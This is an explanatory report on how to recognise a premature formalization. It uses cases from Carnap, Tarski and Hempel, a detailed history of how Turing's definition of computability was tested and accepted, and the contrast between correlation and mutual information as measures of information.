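# Warning signs that a candidate formalization is premature

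## What a premature formalization is

Formalization replaces an informal concept with an exact definition, usually in the language of logic or mathematics. Physicists did this to "hot" and "cold", mathematicians to "continuous", and logicians to "true". Some of these definitions lasted. In 1936 Alan Turing formalized the idea of being calculable by a fixed procedure, and his definition of computability is still the standard one. Other definitions looked just as exact when they appeared, but researchers later replaced or abandoned them.

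A formalization is premature if it defines the wrong concept because nobody yet understood the informal one well enough. This is hard to notice at the time, since a premature definition can be precise, consistent and pleasant to work with. People are therefore interested in warning signs, which are observable features of a definition, or of the work on it, that supposedly reveal the problem early.

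### From "warm" to temperature

In this report, the target concept is the informal concept that someone wants to define, and the candidate formalization is the exact definition they propose in its place.

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the concept "warm" to illustrate how scientific concepts develop. People first sort things into warm and cold, then learn to say that one thing is warmer than another, and finally assign numbers, so that a room has a temperature of 25 degrees centigrade. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, recounts the example. Carnap was largely guessing about the early stages, though the philosopher of science James Justus points out that detailed historical work on thermometry matches his account remarkably well.

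Here "warm" is the target and temperature is the candidate, and the two sometimes disagree. Tap water feels warm to someone who has just come in from the snow and cool to the same person an hour later, while the thermometer shows no change. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, discusses such disagreements, which arise from changes in the person's body. Carnap thought that everyone has become used to trusting the thermometer over the feeling, and that these disagreements don't make temperature a worse replacement for "warm".

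Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, the target the explicandum and the candidate the explicatum. He wanted four things from a candidate:

- Similarity to the target. People should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, but Carnap allowed "considerable differences".
- Exactness. The rules for using the new concept should connect it with other scientific concepts. Carnap later said that the only essential requirement was for the candidate to be more precise than the target.
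- Fruitfulness. The concept should help people to formulate many general statements, which are laws in an empirical science and theorems in logic or mathematics.
- Simplicity. This matters only for choosing between candidates that do about equally well on everything else.

Carnap's example of fruitfulness was the fish. In its old sense the word covered whales, because whales live in water. Zoologists found that animals living in water have few other properties in common, whereas cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates with lifelong gills have many. Cutting out the whales therefore let them state more generalizations, and they accepted the loss of similarity as the price. (Modern zoologists would give ancestry as the reason for excluding whales, as Justus notes.)

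All four criteria come in degrees, and Carnap set no pass mark. He also did not believe in a single correct explicatum. Several can coexist for different purposes, and each can later be explicated further. A candidate can therefore do badly by Carnap's criteria without anyone being able to show that it is wrong. The logician Hao Wang concluded in *On Formalization* (1955) that defenders of an exact theory can almost always fend off the charge that it does not fit the facts, because critics must learn its new technical language before judging it, and even the technical usages resist full explanation.

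### Tarski's test in advance

The logician Alfred Tarski worked in a stricter way. Before giving a definition of truth he wrote down what any adequate definition would have to imply. His stock example, in Tarski (1944), *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, is that the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The general pattern is

(T) X is true if, and only if, p

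where "p" stands for any sentence of the language in question and "X" for a name of that sentence. A definition is materially adequate, in Tarski's phrase, if every equivalence of this form follows from it. He also wanted it to be formally correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, this means that the definition has, or is provably equivalent to one that has, the form "for all x, x is true if and only if φ(x)", where the word "true" does not occur in φ.

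Any two definitions of truth that pass Tarski's test agree on every sentence of the language, because each makes a sentence p true exactly when p. Tarski drew this conclusion himself.

Writing the test down first also exposed a difficulty that no definition could avoid. If a language has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, someone can construct a sentence in it that amounts to "this sentence is not true". The matching instance of (T) then makes that sentence true if and only if it is not true. Tarski concluded that one must define truth for a language in a second, richer language, and can do so rigorously only if the first language has an exactly specified structure.

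Few targets have anything like (T). For example, nobody has a comparable list of required consequences for "explains" or "is alive", and a test written in advance is only as good as its author's understanding of the target. Tarski himself thought that "true" stands for several different concepts and that the sensible course was to give each its own name. He said he would not mind if a congress of truth theorists voted to call his own concept "frue".

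### The paradox of adequate formalization

Fruitfulness has no counterpart in Tarski's two requirements, as the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes observed in *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization* (2014). Adding it creates a tension now called the paradox of adequate formalization. A formalization is more fruitful if it reveals something that people could not see in the informal concept, but the closer it stays to that concept, the less it may add.

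Someone could define a "warm" object as one that most healthy people would call warm on touching it. This definition would match ordinary usage almost perfectly but add almost nothing to physics. Temperature let physicists find laws about gases, melting and boiling, partly because it doesn't depend on how warm an object feels.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication of this sort changes the subject, because a different concept doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the ordinary one. Carnap answered that many philosophical puzzles exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous, so a puzzle that disappears in a more exact language was never a real problem. Strawson's objection has force when the goal is to understand the ordinary concept, but much less when the goal is to find laws or prove theorems. Most of the definitions that people call premature were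 meant for finding laws or proving theorems.

The paradox makes it awkward to judge a new definition. Differing from the target cannot by itself count as a fault, since the fish and thermometer examples differ from their targets too. Extra exactness is sometimes indispensable and sometimes spurious. Wang points out that mathematicians needed an exact definition of a continuous curve before they could ask whether such a curve can fill a space. But Wang also quotes the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who declined to work out the logic of his theory of probability in detail because that would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two.

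### Slips, narrow definitions and premature ones

Definitions go wrong in different ways, and most of them are harmless.

A slip is a fault that an author can correct without rethinking the target. For example, a mathematician who mistakenly leaves 1 out of the natural numbers has got one case wrong and can put it back. The reasons for wanting a concept of natural number stay the same. In *Defectiveness of formal concepts* (2024), the philosopher Carolin Antos takes a formal concept to have an extension (the set of things it applies to) that never changes. On this view, the numbers with 1 and the numbers without it fall under two distinct concepts. That is a reasonable way to count exact concepts, but the correction still changes only the candidate and leaves the target the same.

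Other definitions are sound but cover less than the informal word does. Ecologists long spoke of a "balance of nature", and Justus describes two exact definitions of ecological stability that took its place. One comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Let x(t) describe the community at time t, for instance by the abundance of each species, and let x* be its equilibrium. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

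$$|x(t_0)-x^*|<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; |x(t)-x^*|<\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t\ge t_0 .$$

Under Lyapunov's definition, a community is stable if it stays close to equilibrium whenever it starts close enough. The ecologist David Tilman proposed the other definition in 1999. It divides the community's average total biomass by the standard deviation of that total over time, so less fluctuation means more stability. A community can be stable in the Lyapunov sense and still score poorly on Tilman's measure if storms keep disturbing it. The definitions also suit different work. Lyapunov's gives theorists powerful methods for analysing models, but testing it in the field requires either an accurate model, which ecologists usually lack, or observation over an unlimited time. Neither definition is a mistake in itself. The problem arises only when someone presents one as a complete account of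 stability, and they can fix it by stating the narrower property they mean.

A premature formalization is worse, because neither a small correction nor a narrower label can fix it. A physicist who defined warmth as the total heat in a body, before anyone had separated heat from temperature, would have to call a bathtub of lukewarm water warmer than a cup of boiling tea. The physicist could add an exception for bathtubs, but lakes would raise the same problem. The question "how hot is it?" conflates two quantities, and until someone discovers this, more precision only entrenches the confusion.

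Carnap came close to this with the concept of confirmation, the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence that supports it. The philosopher Carl Hempel had observed in 1945 that apparent truisms about confirmation, taken together, make every statement confirm every other. In short, the argument is that any evidence E confirms the statement "E and H", where H is any unrelated hypothesis, because E establishes half of it. Whatever confirms a statement also confirms what follows from it, and H follows from "E and H", so E confirms H.

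The solution was to distinguish two concepts of confirmation. E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), H's prior probability. Evidence that raises a hypothesis from 1% to 30% confirms it incrementally but leaves it unlikely. Evidence that lowers one from 99% to 95% counts against it but leaves it well confirmed in the absolute sense. Hempel's puzzle comes from mixing the two. E normally raises the probability of "E and H", which confirms that statement incrementally. Evidence that confirms a statement absolutely also confirms its consequences absolutely, because a consequence is at least as probable as the statement it follows from, but the same inference can fail for incremental confirmation.

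In the 1962 preface to the second edition of his 1950 book, Carnap admitted that parts of the first edition had failed to distinguish the two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless counts his account of confirmation among the field's success stories. So a formalization with a confused target can still succeed if someone eventually separates the concepts and each gets a workable definition.

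This is consistent with Carnap's view that no explicatum is the single correct one, because a premature definition is wrong for the purpose that led people to want a definition. For example, engineers use the total heat in a body every day, but that quantity doesn't determine whether tea will burn someone's tongue.

### Which cases count as failures

A warning sign is useful to the extent that it appears more often among definitions that failed than among those that succeeded. This report sorts definitions into the two groups only by what people did with them. A candidate failed if the people working on the target replaced or abandoned it, and succeeded if it became their standard definition. Correcting a small mistake in a definition does not count as replacing it.

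The rule for deciding whether a definition failed must leave out the warning signs. If a definition counted as a failure whenever it had collected many counterexamples, then every failure would have many counterexamples and no success would. The sign would look infallible, but only because of how failure was defined. Likewise, a doctor who defined influenza as having a fever would find that fever predicts influenza every time. If the rule leaves out the signs, there can be false alarms, where a sign appears for a definition that later succeeds.

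One of the signs, that a definition no longer guides research, can be hard to distinguish from researchers abandoning the definition, because they soon stop using a definition they get nothing out of. The sign is informative only if someone could have observed it while the definition was still in use.

The rule has its own drawbacks. Communities can drop a good definition when fashions change, and they can keep a poor one for a long time. Wang remarked that a sufficiently complicated system and a fairly big, energetic group of people who enjoy elaborating it are enough to make a powerful school of learning. The rule also can't settle some cases, such as the two definitions of stability that ecologists still use. And a definition that fails was not always premature, since people may abandon one that was right for a narrower target because they lost interest in that target. The rule is crude,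 but two people who disagree about whether a definition was good can still apply it and get the same answer.

### The signs

The proposed signs are these, roughly in the order in which a reader of a new definition could look for them.

- The argument for the definition does not single it out, because it would support a rival definition with different verdicts equally well.
- The definition shows representation dependence, which means that its verdicts change when someone changes an arbitrary choice of language, coding, units or variables.
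- Someone finds a trivialization result, a proof that the definition applies to everything, applies to nothing, or draws none of the distinctions that its author wanted.
- Counterexamples multiply, a counterexample being a case on which the definition and people's considered judgement about the target disagree.
- Patches accumulate: defenders keep adding clauses to deal with known counterexamples, and the clauses are ad hoc, with no support beyond fitting the cases they were made to fit.
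- The definition no longer guides research, in that people working with it stop getting new questions, laws or theorems from it.

The list of warning signs leaves out outright inconsistency because scientific communities already accept a contradiction as a sign that something is wrong, as Antos notes. The only open question is where the fault lies.

A reader can check the argument and the representation from the text alone on the day of the proposal. The search for a trivialization result can start the same day, but only a positive result is conclusive, since a proof that nobody finds in the first week may turn up ten years later. A good critic may produce a counterexample within the hour, but a single one could point to a slip or to a deliberate departure like the whales, so it takes several to show a pattern. Patches also take time to judge, because defenders must first revise the definition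 repeatedly.

Loss of guidance takes longest and is the easiest to miss, because a definition that stops guiding further work produces no event that a critic could point to. Exact theories about foundations face no immediate tests, and Wang said that the worst that can happen to them "is not refutation but neglect".

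## How Turing's definition of computability was tested and accepted

Turing computability is the standard example of a successful formalization, but not everyone accepted it at once. The logician Alonzo Church had proposed an equivalent definition a few years earlier. One of Church's students tried to refute it, and Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, rejected it. Their reasons are well documented, so we can tell fairly clearly what a careful observer could have known at each date.

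### The target, and a class that was too narrow

The target concept is a function whose values a person could work out by following fixed rules. Long multiplication is a familiar case. Logicians call a procedure of this kind an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one:

- It consists of finitely many exact instructions.
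- Anyone who follows it without error gets the result after finitely many steps.
- A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

A method can count as effective even if a person could finish it only in principle. For example, a person can test whether a formula of propositional logic is true in every case by writing out its truth table. This method is effective even though the table for a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, more than anyone could ever write out.

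The conditions are informal, since nobody has defined "insight". For a long time this did no harm, because mathematicians could recognize an effective method when they saw one. But in 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable, and called this the main problem of mathematical logic. If someone found such a method, they could show it to others without defining "effective method", but proving that none existed would require an exact definition, because the proof would have to cover every possible method.

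One exact class of calculable functions already existed. A primitive recursion gives a function's value at 0 and then a rule for getting from its value at n to its value at n + 1:

$$f(0,x)=g(x),\qquad f(n+1,x)=h(n,f(n,x),x)$$

Here g and h are functions already defined. Multiplication, for example, comes from addition by the rules x · 0 = 0 and x · (n + 1) = x · n + x. The primitive recursive functions are those that can be built from a few trivial functions, such as adding 1, by recursions of this kind and by substituting functions into one another. Richard Dedekind defined addition, multiplication and powers by such recursions in 1888. Gödel used the class as a tool in his 1931 proof that arithmetic contains undecidable sentences, and called its members "recursive".

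Nearly every function in elementary arithmetic is primitive recursive, so it would have been natural to guess that every calculable function is. Ackermann published a proof in 1928 that this is false. His counterexample uses a recursion on two variables at once, and textbooks now usually give a simplified version:

$$A(0,n)=n+1,\qquad A(m+1,0)=A(m,1),\qquad A(m+1,n+1)=A(m,A(m+1,n))$$

Anyone can calculate with these rules. For instance, A(1,1) = A(0, A(1,0)) = A(0, A(0,1)) = A(0,2) = 3. The calculation always ends, because each use of a rule either lowers the first number or keeps it and lowers the second.

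The values grow very fast. With m = 1 the function adds 2 to n, with m = 2 it gives 2n + 3, and with m = 3 it gives 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. A(4,2) has 19,729 digits. This growth puts A outside the class of primitive recursive functions. For every primitive recursive function f of one variable, some fixed m satisfies f(n) < A(m,n) for all n, because each step in building f raises the required m by only a limited amount. If A were primitive recursive, then A(n,n) would be too, so some m would satisfy A(n,n) < A(m,n) for all n. Setting n = m gives A(m,m) < A(m,m), which is impossible.

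A diagonal argument gives the same result without any calculation of growth. A person could list all the definitions by primitive recursion, shortest first, and get a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … of all the primitive recursive functions of one variable. Now let

$$d(n)=f_n(n)+1$$

To work out d(7), a person finds the definition of f₇, calculates f₇(7) and adds 1. So d is calculable, but it isn't on the list, because it differs from each fₙ at n.

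Adding d to the class does not help, because someone can list the enlarged class and repeat the argument. In the 1930s Rózsa Péter studied double recursions, triple recursions and so on, and each level of her hierarchy leaves out a calculable function for the same reason. The diagonal argument applies to any class of functions that can be listed by rule, provided that every listed function has a value for every number. The argument therefore gave reason to doubt that any exact definition could cover all the calculable functions.

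### Church's proposal

Church found his definition while working on a new system of logic, which he presented in lectures at Princeton in 1931–32 and which later turned out to be inconsistent. The system included a notation for functions in which λx[x² + 1] stands for the function that takes x to x² + 1. Applying this function to 3 means replacing x with 3, which gives 3² + 1. Church called this step a reduction.

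The notation still works if numbers and arithmetic are left out and only variables, λ and application remain. Church represented the number n by a formula that applies a function n times:

$$1=\lambda fx.f(x),\qquad 2=\lambda fx.f(f(x)),\qquad 3=\lambda fx.f(f(f(x)))$$

A function φ is λ-definable if there is a formula F such that F, applied to the formula for any number n, reduces to the formula for φ(n). The formula for n applies a function f n times, so adding 1 is easy to define by applying f once more.

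Subtracting 1 is much harder, because nothing in the notation removes an f. In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, Kleene (1981) recalled solving the problem at the dentist's early in 1932, when he was Church's doctoral student. He used triples of numbers and a rule that turns (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1). Starting from (1, 1, 1), the rule gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 4, 5). After n steps, the first number in the triple is the predecessor of n, if 1 counts as its own predecessor. When Kleene showed him this, Church said he had just about convinced himself that no such definition existed.

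This discovery made them wonder which other functions were λ-definable. Kleene kept thinking of calculable functions and finding formulas for them. He covered primitive recursion and double recursion, and then a more powerful operation, the search for the least number y with some checkable property R(x,y). A person can carry out such a search by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. If such a y exists for every x, the resulting function is calculable, even when nobody can say in advance how long the search will take.

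By the autumn of 1933 the notion of λ-definability was circulating among logicians at Princeton, and Church then proposed that the λ-definable functions are all the calculable ones. Kleene tried to refute him with a diagonal argument, but quickly saw why it would not work and, in his own words, "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

The argument fails because some λ-formulas go on reducing forever. We can list the formulas by rule as F₁, F₂, F₃, …, but the function φₙ that Fₙ defines may be partial, meaning it has no value for some numbers. If we again let d(n) = φₙ(n) + 1, then d may well be λ-definable, say by Fₖ. In that case d(k) is both φₖ(k) and φₖ(k) + 1. This was a contradiction for the primitive recursive functions, but here it only means that the calculation of φₖ(k) never ends, so d has no value at k.

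To try to rescue the argument, Kleene could have struck out every formula whose calculations sometimes fail to end, or set d(n) = 1 whenever φₙ(n) has no value. Either way, the person calculating d would have to know which calculations end. Waiting does not settle this, because a calculation that has run for a million steps may stop at the next one. An effective method for telling which calculations end would have proved Church wrong, but nobody had one.

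Surviving the diagonal argument was evidence that a class was broad enough, since the argument defeats every class in Péter's hierarchy. But a class can survive it and still be too narrow. One example is the class of λ-definable functions that have a value everywhere and take only even values. No rule can list these functions either, so the diagonal argument fails against them too, yet the class leaves out the function n + 1.

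Gödel, who arrived in Princeton in the autumn of 1933, regarded the proposal "as thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter that Church wrote to Kleene in 1935. Church replied that he would undertake to prove that λ-definability covered any definition Gödel suggested that seemed even partially satisfactory.

In his lectures in the spring of 1934, Gödel presented a definition based on a suggestion by the French logician Jacques Herbrand. Under this definition, a function is general recursive if there is a finite system of equations from which, for each input x, a person can derive exactly one equation of the form φ(x) = m by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. The three rules for Ackermann's function are a system of this kind. But Gödel did not claim he had found what Church was looking for. He wrote in 1965 that at the time he was not at all convinced that his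 concept covered every possible recursion.

Gödel's doubts were reasonable. The evidence for λ-definability was that it covered many functions and had survived one general attempt to refute it. This did not explain why a person following rules could never compute a function that is not λ-definable.

### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

Alan Turing, who was working in England and learned of the Princeton results only when his paper was almost ready, started from the person. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared someone computing a number to a machine that can be in only finitely many conditions, and justified this by the fact that human memory is limited. ("Computer" then meant a person who did calculations for a living.) Later in the paper he asked what a person can possibly do in the course of a computation, and narrowed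 the answer down step by step:

1. People often calculate on squared paper, but they don't need its two dimensions. A strip of squares, or tape, is enough.
2. There are only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so little that nobody could tell them apart. A person who needs more can use strings of symbols, as people do in writing 17.
3. A person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Few people can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, and to find out they have to go through the digits one by one.
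4. The person has only finitely many relevant states of mind, since with infinitely many some would be too similar to keep apart. Anyone who needs to remember more can write it down.
5. A single step changes at most one symbol, on a square that the person is looking at. Larger changes consist of several such steps.
6. Between steps, the person's gaze moves only a limited distance along the tape. To find something further away, they have to search for it.

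The person's state of mind and the symbols in view settle what happens next. A machine can therefore do the same work if it has one internal state for each state of mind. In Turing's simplest version the machine looks at one square at a time, and a finite table describes it completely:

$$\delta(q,s)=(s',\,\text{move},\,q')$$

This means that a machine in state q that is scanning the symbol s replaces it by s′, moves one square left or right or stays where it is, and goes into state q′. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 … forever. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it skips a square, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it skips another square and returns to the first state. (He left alternate squares free for rough notes.)

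Turing gave a second version of the argument that avoids states of mind, which some readers might find too obscure to rely on. In this version, a person does one step at a time, and after each step goes away and forgets everything. Before leaving, the person must write a note explaining how to carry on. The note replaces the state of mind and, unlike it, is a finite string of symbols that anyone can inspect.

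Turing admitted that arguments for his definition ultimately rest on intuition. He supplemented them by showing that his machines can compute many familiar numbers, including π, e and every real algebraic number. He also explained why the diagonal argument doesn't defeat the definition. To carry it out, a person would need a general way of telling which machines print digits forever, and he proved that no machine can do this.

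The claim that Turing machines can compute every function for which there is an effective method is now called the Church–Turing thesis. The converse is easy to show, because a person can follow a machine's table with pencil and paper, without any ingenuity.

### Three definitions of one class

Church and Kleene published proofs in 1936 that the λ-definable functions are exactly the general recursive ones. Turing outlined a proof in an appendix to his paper that his machines agree with λ-definability, and gave the details in 1937. So for any function φ that assigns a number to every number,

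$$\varphi\ \text{is λ-definable}\iff\varphi\ \text{is general recursive}\iff\varphi\ \text{is Turing computable}$$

Kleene also proved a theorem that helps to explain the agreement. Every general recursive function can be put in the form

$$\varphi(x)=U\bigl(\mu y\,T(e,x,y)\bigr)$$

where μy means "the least y such that". The number e encodes the equations that define φ, and y encodes a whole calculation, written out from beginning to end. T checks that y is a correct and complete calculation from e for the input x, and U reads off the answer. Both T and U are primitive recursive. All that the old class had lacked was one search without a limit fixed in advance.

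The same method works for Turing machines and λ-formulas, because checking a single step of either is simple arithmetic once the symbols have numbers. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrei Markov and Raymond Smullyan also turned out to be equivalent.

Church and Turing used these results to settle Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. In 1936 they independently proved that no effective method can decide whether a formula of first-order logic is provable, assuming that their definitions cover all effective methods. Hilbert and Ackermann had written in 1928 that they expected a computational treatment of such formulas to be possible, but they removed the sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

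Church preferred Turing's argument to his own. In a 1937 review he wrote that Turing's version makes the identification with effectiveness in the ordinary sense "evident immediately". Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only once he had seen Turing's paper. In 1979, the logician Martin Davis told Kleene that he thought Kleene's theorem, and the equivalence between Gödel's definition of general recursiveness and Kleene's version of it, had also helped to persuade Gödel. Turing's paper and Kleene's results appeared within about a year of each other, so nobody can now separate their influence on Gödel with much confidence.

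Post independently worked out almost the same machines as Turing in 1936. Church had presented his own proposal as a definition of "effectively calculable", but Post called it a working hypothesis and objected that disguising it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Post. Although a stipulated definition cannot be false, the claim that it covers everything a person can calculate by rule could be.

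In 1946 Gödel explained why he thought computability was so important. Logicians had been able to define earlier notions, such as "provable", only relative to a particular formal system, and each system left something out. Computability was the first such notion to have an exact definition that did not depend on the formalism chosen. Gödel called it a kind of miracle that the diagonal argument does not lead outside the class of computable functions.

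### Could all the definitions share a mistake?

The logician Georg Kreisel later objected that the agreement between the definitions proves less than it seems to, because they might all contain the same systematic error.

The narrower class from the 1920s shows that the worry is fair. Several variations on primitive recursion look more powerful but define the same functions. Computer programs in which every loop runs for a number of rounds fixed before it starts also define exactly these functions, though they look nothing like Dedekind's equations. All of these definitions leave out Ackermann's function.

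Kleene's theorem makes the objection more precise. His method covers any formalism in which checking a single step is simple arithmetic, so another such formalism was almost certain to agree with the others. This agreement makes it unlikely that Church or Turing merely overlooked something when setting up a definition, but it doesn't rule out an effective method whose steps are of some other kind.

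Turing's analysis is a better answer to Kreisel because it gives reasons why the individual steps must be simple. Anyone who thinks the class is too narrow would have to say which of Turing's limits a person following rules could exceed. It is implausible, for example, that people can distinguish infinitely many symbols or take in an unlimited stretch of paper at a glance.

Later logicians turned this kind of reasoning into theorems. In *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) started from three postulates about algorithms in general. Roughly, an algorithm proceeds in separate steps, its states are mathematical structures in which the particular choice of objects doesn't matter, and each step depends on only a fixed, finite part of the current state. The last postulate serves much the same purpose as Turing's limit on what a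 person can see at once. They added a fourth requirement that limits an algorithm's starting operations to basic arithmetic, because otherwise an uncomputable function could be included among them. From these four requirements they proved that every numerical function an algorithm can calculate is recursive.

Their proof is only as convincing as its postulates, which people have to judge against the informal concept. But a short list of postulates is much easier to examine than the whole thesis. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, distinguishes two traditions of such analysis, one running from Turing to Robin Gandy and Wilfried Sieg and the other from Andrei Kolmogorov to Dershowitz and Gurevich. He argues that both include a step missing from Carnap's account of explication. After clarifying the target and before defining it exactly, these authors wrote down a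 half-formal version of it, such as Turing's list of limits.

Some disagreement remains over whether every computation procedure reduces to Turing's basic steps. Israel (2002), in *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*, discusses two reasons to think that some might not. Gödel argued that the mind develops with use, so the number of states it can distinguish might grow without limit. That may be true of mathematicians, but someone who relies on a growing understanding is no longer following fixed rules without insight. Gandy was concerned with machines, which might change any number of symbols at once and so break Turing's fifth limit. He therefore set out separate principles for machines and proved that any device obeying them still computes only Turing-computable functions.

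A more basic question is whether the informal concept was definite enough for anyone to prove things about it. Philosophers say a concept has open texture if cases can always arise in which neither its established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. *Open texture, rigor, and proof* (Zayton 2022) examines the worry that open texture would undermine the certainty of mathematical proofs. "Calculable" may once have been such a concept. Before the 1930s, someone could have denied that Ackermann's function is calculable on the grounds that nobody will ever write down most of its values. If usage left that open, logicians partly decided what the word would mean, and a proof of the thesis applies to the concept as they sharpened it.

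### What an observer could have known

In mid-1934 it would have been sensible to suspend judgement on whether λ-definability covered all calculable functions. An observer could have known that it covered every one anyone had tried, including one that Church, its inventor, had expected it not to cover, and that the diagonal argument did not refute it. But nobody had published a proof that Gödel's new definition agreed with Church's, and Gödel trusted neither as a complete account. The logic that λ-notation came from had also just been found inconsistent.

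By the end of 1937, published proofs had shown that three definitions with separate origins were equivalent. Turing had derived one of them from the limits of a person calculating with pencil and paper, and Church had publicly endorsed his argument. The definitions had also been used to settle what Hilbert and Ackermann considered the main problem of logic. Anyone who accepted the thesis then would have relied mainly on Turing's analysis, with the equivalence proofs as a check on it.

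Over the next nine years no counterexample appeared. The thesis gained less new support than before, but people found many more uses for it. Kleene used the definition in 1943 to classify the predicates of arithmetic by how far they are from being computable, and in 1944 Post posed a problem about degrees of unsolvability that was not solved until 1956. Church had written to Kleene in May 1936 that he hoped for unsolvability results about problems with no obvious connection to logic, and he was still waiting in 1946. Post and Markov published the first such results in 1947, and in 1948 Turing reported that logicians now agreed on his definition.

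## Checking whether the argument for a definition singles it out

Church's first evidence for λ-definability was a list of calculable functions that it covered, but the same list would have supported any broader class equally well. Turing's analysis of how a person calculates left far fewer alternative definitions possible.

In the 2021 LessWrong post *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described a test for how much an argument leaves open. He compared the reasons for a definition to equations and the definition to a solution. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, so someone who picks x = 7 has no grounds for expecting 7 to fit the next equation. Adding x − y = 4 leaves x = 7 and y = 3 as the only solution. Likewise, if many definitions satisfy the stated reasons, those reasons don't support expecting the chosen one to work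 in new uses.

### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth illustrated the test with an invented story about measuring how much one variable tells people about another. In the story, the statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of the correlation coefficient,

$$\rho(X,Y)=\frac{E[XY]-E[X]\,E[Y]}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

where E is the average and σ the standard deviation. Pearson gives three reasons. If there is no information, ρ² is 0. If ρ² is 1, one variable tells us everything about the other. And ρ² is symmetric, so X tells us as much about Y as Y does about X. Engineers at Bell Telephone then design a secure military system in which the signal that outsiders can see has zero correlation with the secret message. The enemy reads the messages anyway.

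A small example shows how this could happen. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let the visible signal be Y = X². Then XY = X³ = X, so XY and X both average 0, and the correlation between X and Y is 0. But an enemy who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 can rule 0 out. Seeing Y raises the enemy's chance of guessing X correctly from 1/3 to 2/3.

Pearson's reasons would have supported other measures too. Wentworth points out that someone could instead use ρ(eˣ, eʸ)², which has all three properties but comes to about 0.07 in the example. Pearson's reasons don't determine which of the two numbers is right. They also leave out the property the engineers relied on, that zero correlation means no information. Pearson promised only that no information would mean zero correlation.

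In the story, Claude Shannon, the real founder of information theory, then proposes mutual information. His reason is that it equals the number of bits that people save, on average, when they send X to someone who already knows Y. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University define it by the first formula below, and a short derivation in Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) leads to the second:

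$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(X)-H(X|Y)$$

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average number of bits that it takes to send X, and H(X|Y) is the number that it still takes once the receiver knows Y. In the example, H(X) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. (Nobody can send 1.585 bits, but five values of X together have 3⁵ = 243 possibilities, which fit into 8 bits, or 1.6 bits each. Larger batches come closer.) If Y is 0, the receiver needs nothing more. If Y is 1, which happens two times in three, it takes 1 more bit to say whether X is −1 or 1. So H(X|Y) is 2/3, and

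$$I(X;Y)\approx 1.585-0.667=0.918\ \text{bits}$$

Once people agree on how to count bits, Shannon's argument allows only one formula. Mutual information is also 0 only if X and Y are independent, in which case seeing Y doesn't change the probability of any value of X. The engineers could have arrived at independence with more work, by requiring zero correlation between X² and Y, between X and sin Y, and so on. A reader of the post observed that requiring this for every pair of functions, one of X and one of Y, is equivalent to requiring zero mutual information.

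Wentworth returned to the example in *Why Agent Foundations?*, where he wrote that the real test of a definition is to prove that whatever satisfies it has the other properties people expect of the concept. A reader objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that the problem with bad definitions is how they generalize, which is different from being slightly off. The mathematics supports him. If the mutual information is 0.0001 bits, seeing Y raises anyone's chance of guessing X by less than one percentage point. A small correlation gives no such guarantee, since the enemy's chance doubled even with a correlation of 0.

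This explains why the test is reasonable. But nobody at Bell made this mistake, so the story is not evidence that the test has detected a real failure.

### Shannon's theorem and its weaker relatives

Mutual information is a difference between entropies, so its case depends partly on whether anything singles out entropy. Shannon proved in 1948 that something does. He wanted a measure H(p₁, …, pₙ) of the uncertainty about which of n outcomes will happen, and set three requirements:

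- A small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in H.
- If all the outcomes are equally likely, H is greater when there are more of them.
- If people make a choice in two stages, H for the whole choice is H for the first stage plus the average H for the second.

The only formula that satisfies all three is

$$H=-K\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where the positive constant K just sets the unit. (The theorem covers separate outcomes. For continuous quantities, the corresponding formula runs into trouble with units, which comes up in the next section.)

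The proof begins with equally likely outcomes. Choosing among 8 of them is the same as choosing between 2 three times in a row, so it must have three times the uncertainty. Reasoning of this kind, together with the second requirement, forces H to be K log n for n equal outcomes. Unequal probabilities then come from grouping. If we put one of three equal outcomes in one group and two in another, the third requirement gives, in bits,

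$$\log_2 3=H\!\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)+\tfrac23\log_2 2$$

so H(1/3, 2/3) is about 0.918. This is the mutual information from the earlier example, where Y told the enemy which group X was in. Grouping works for any fractions, and the first requirement extends the result to irrational probabilities.

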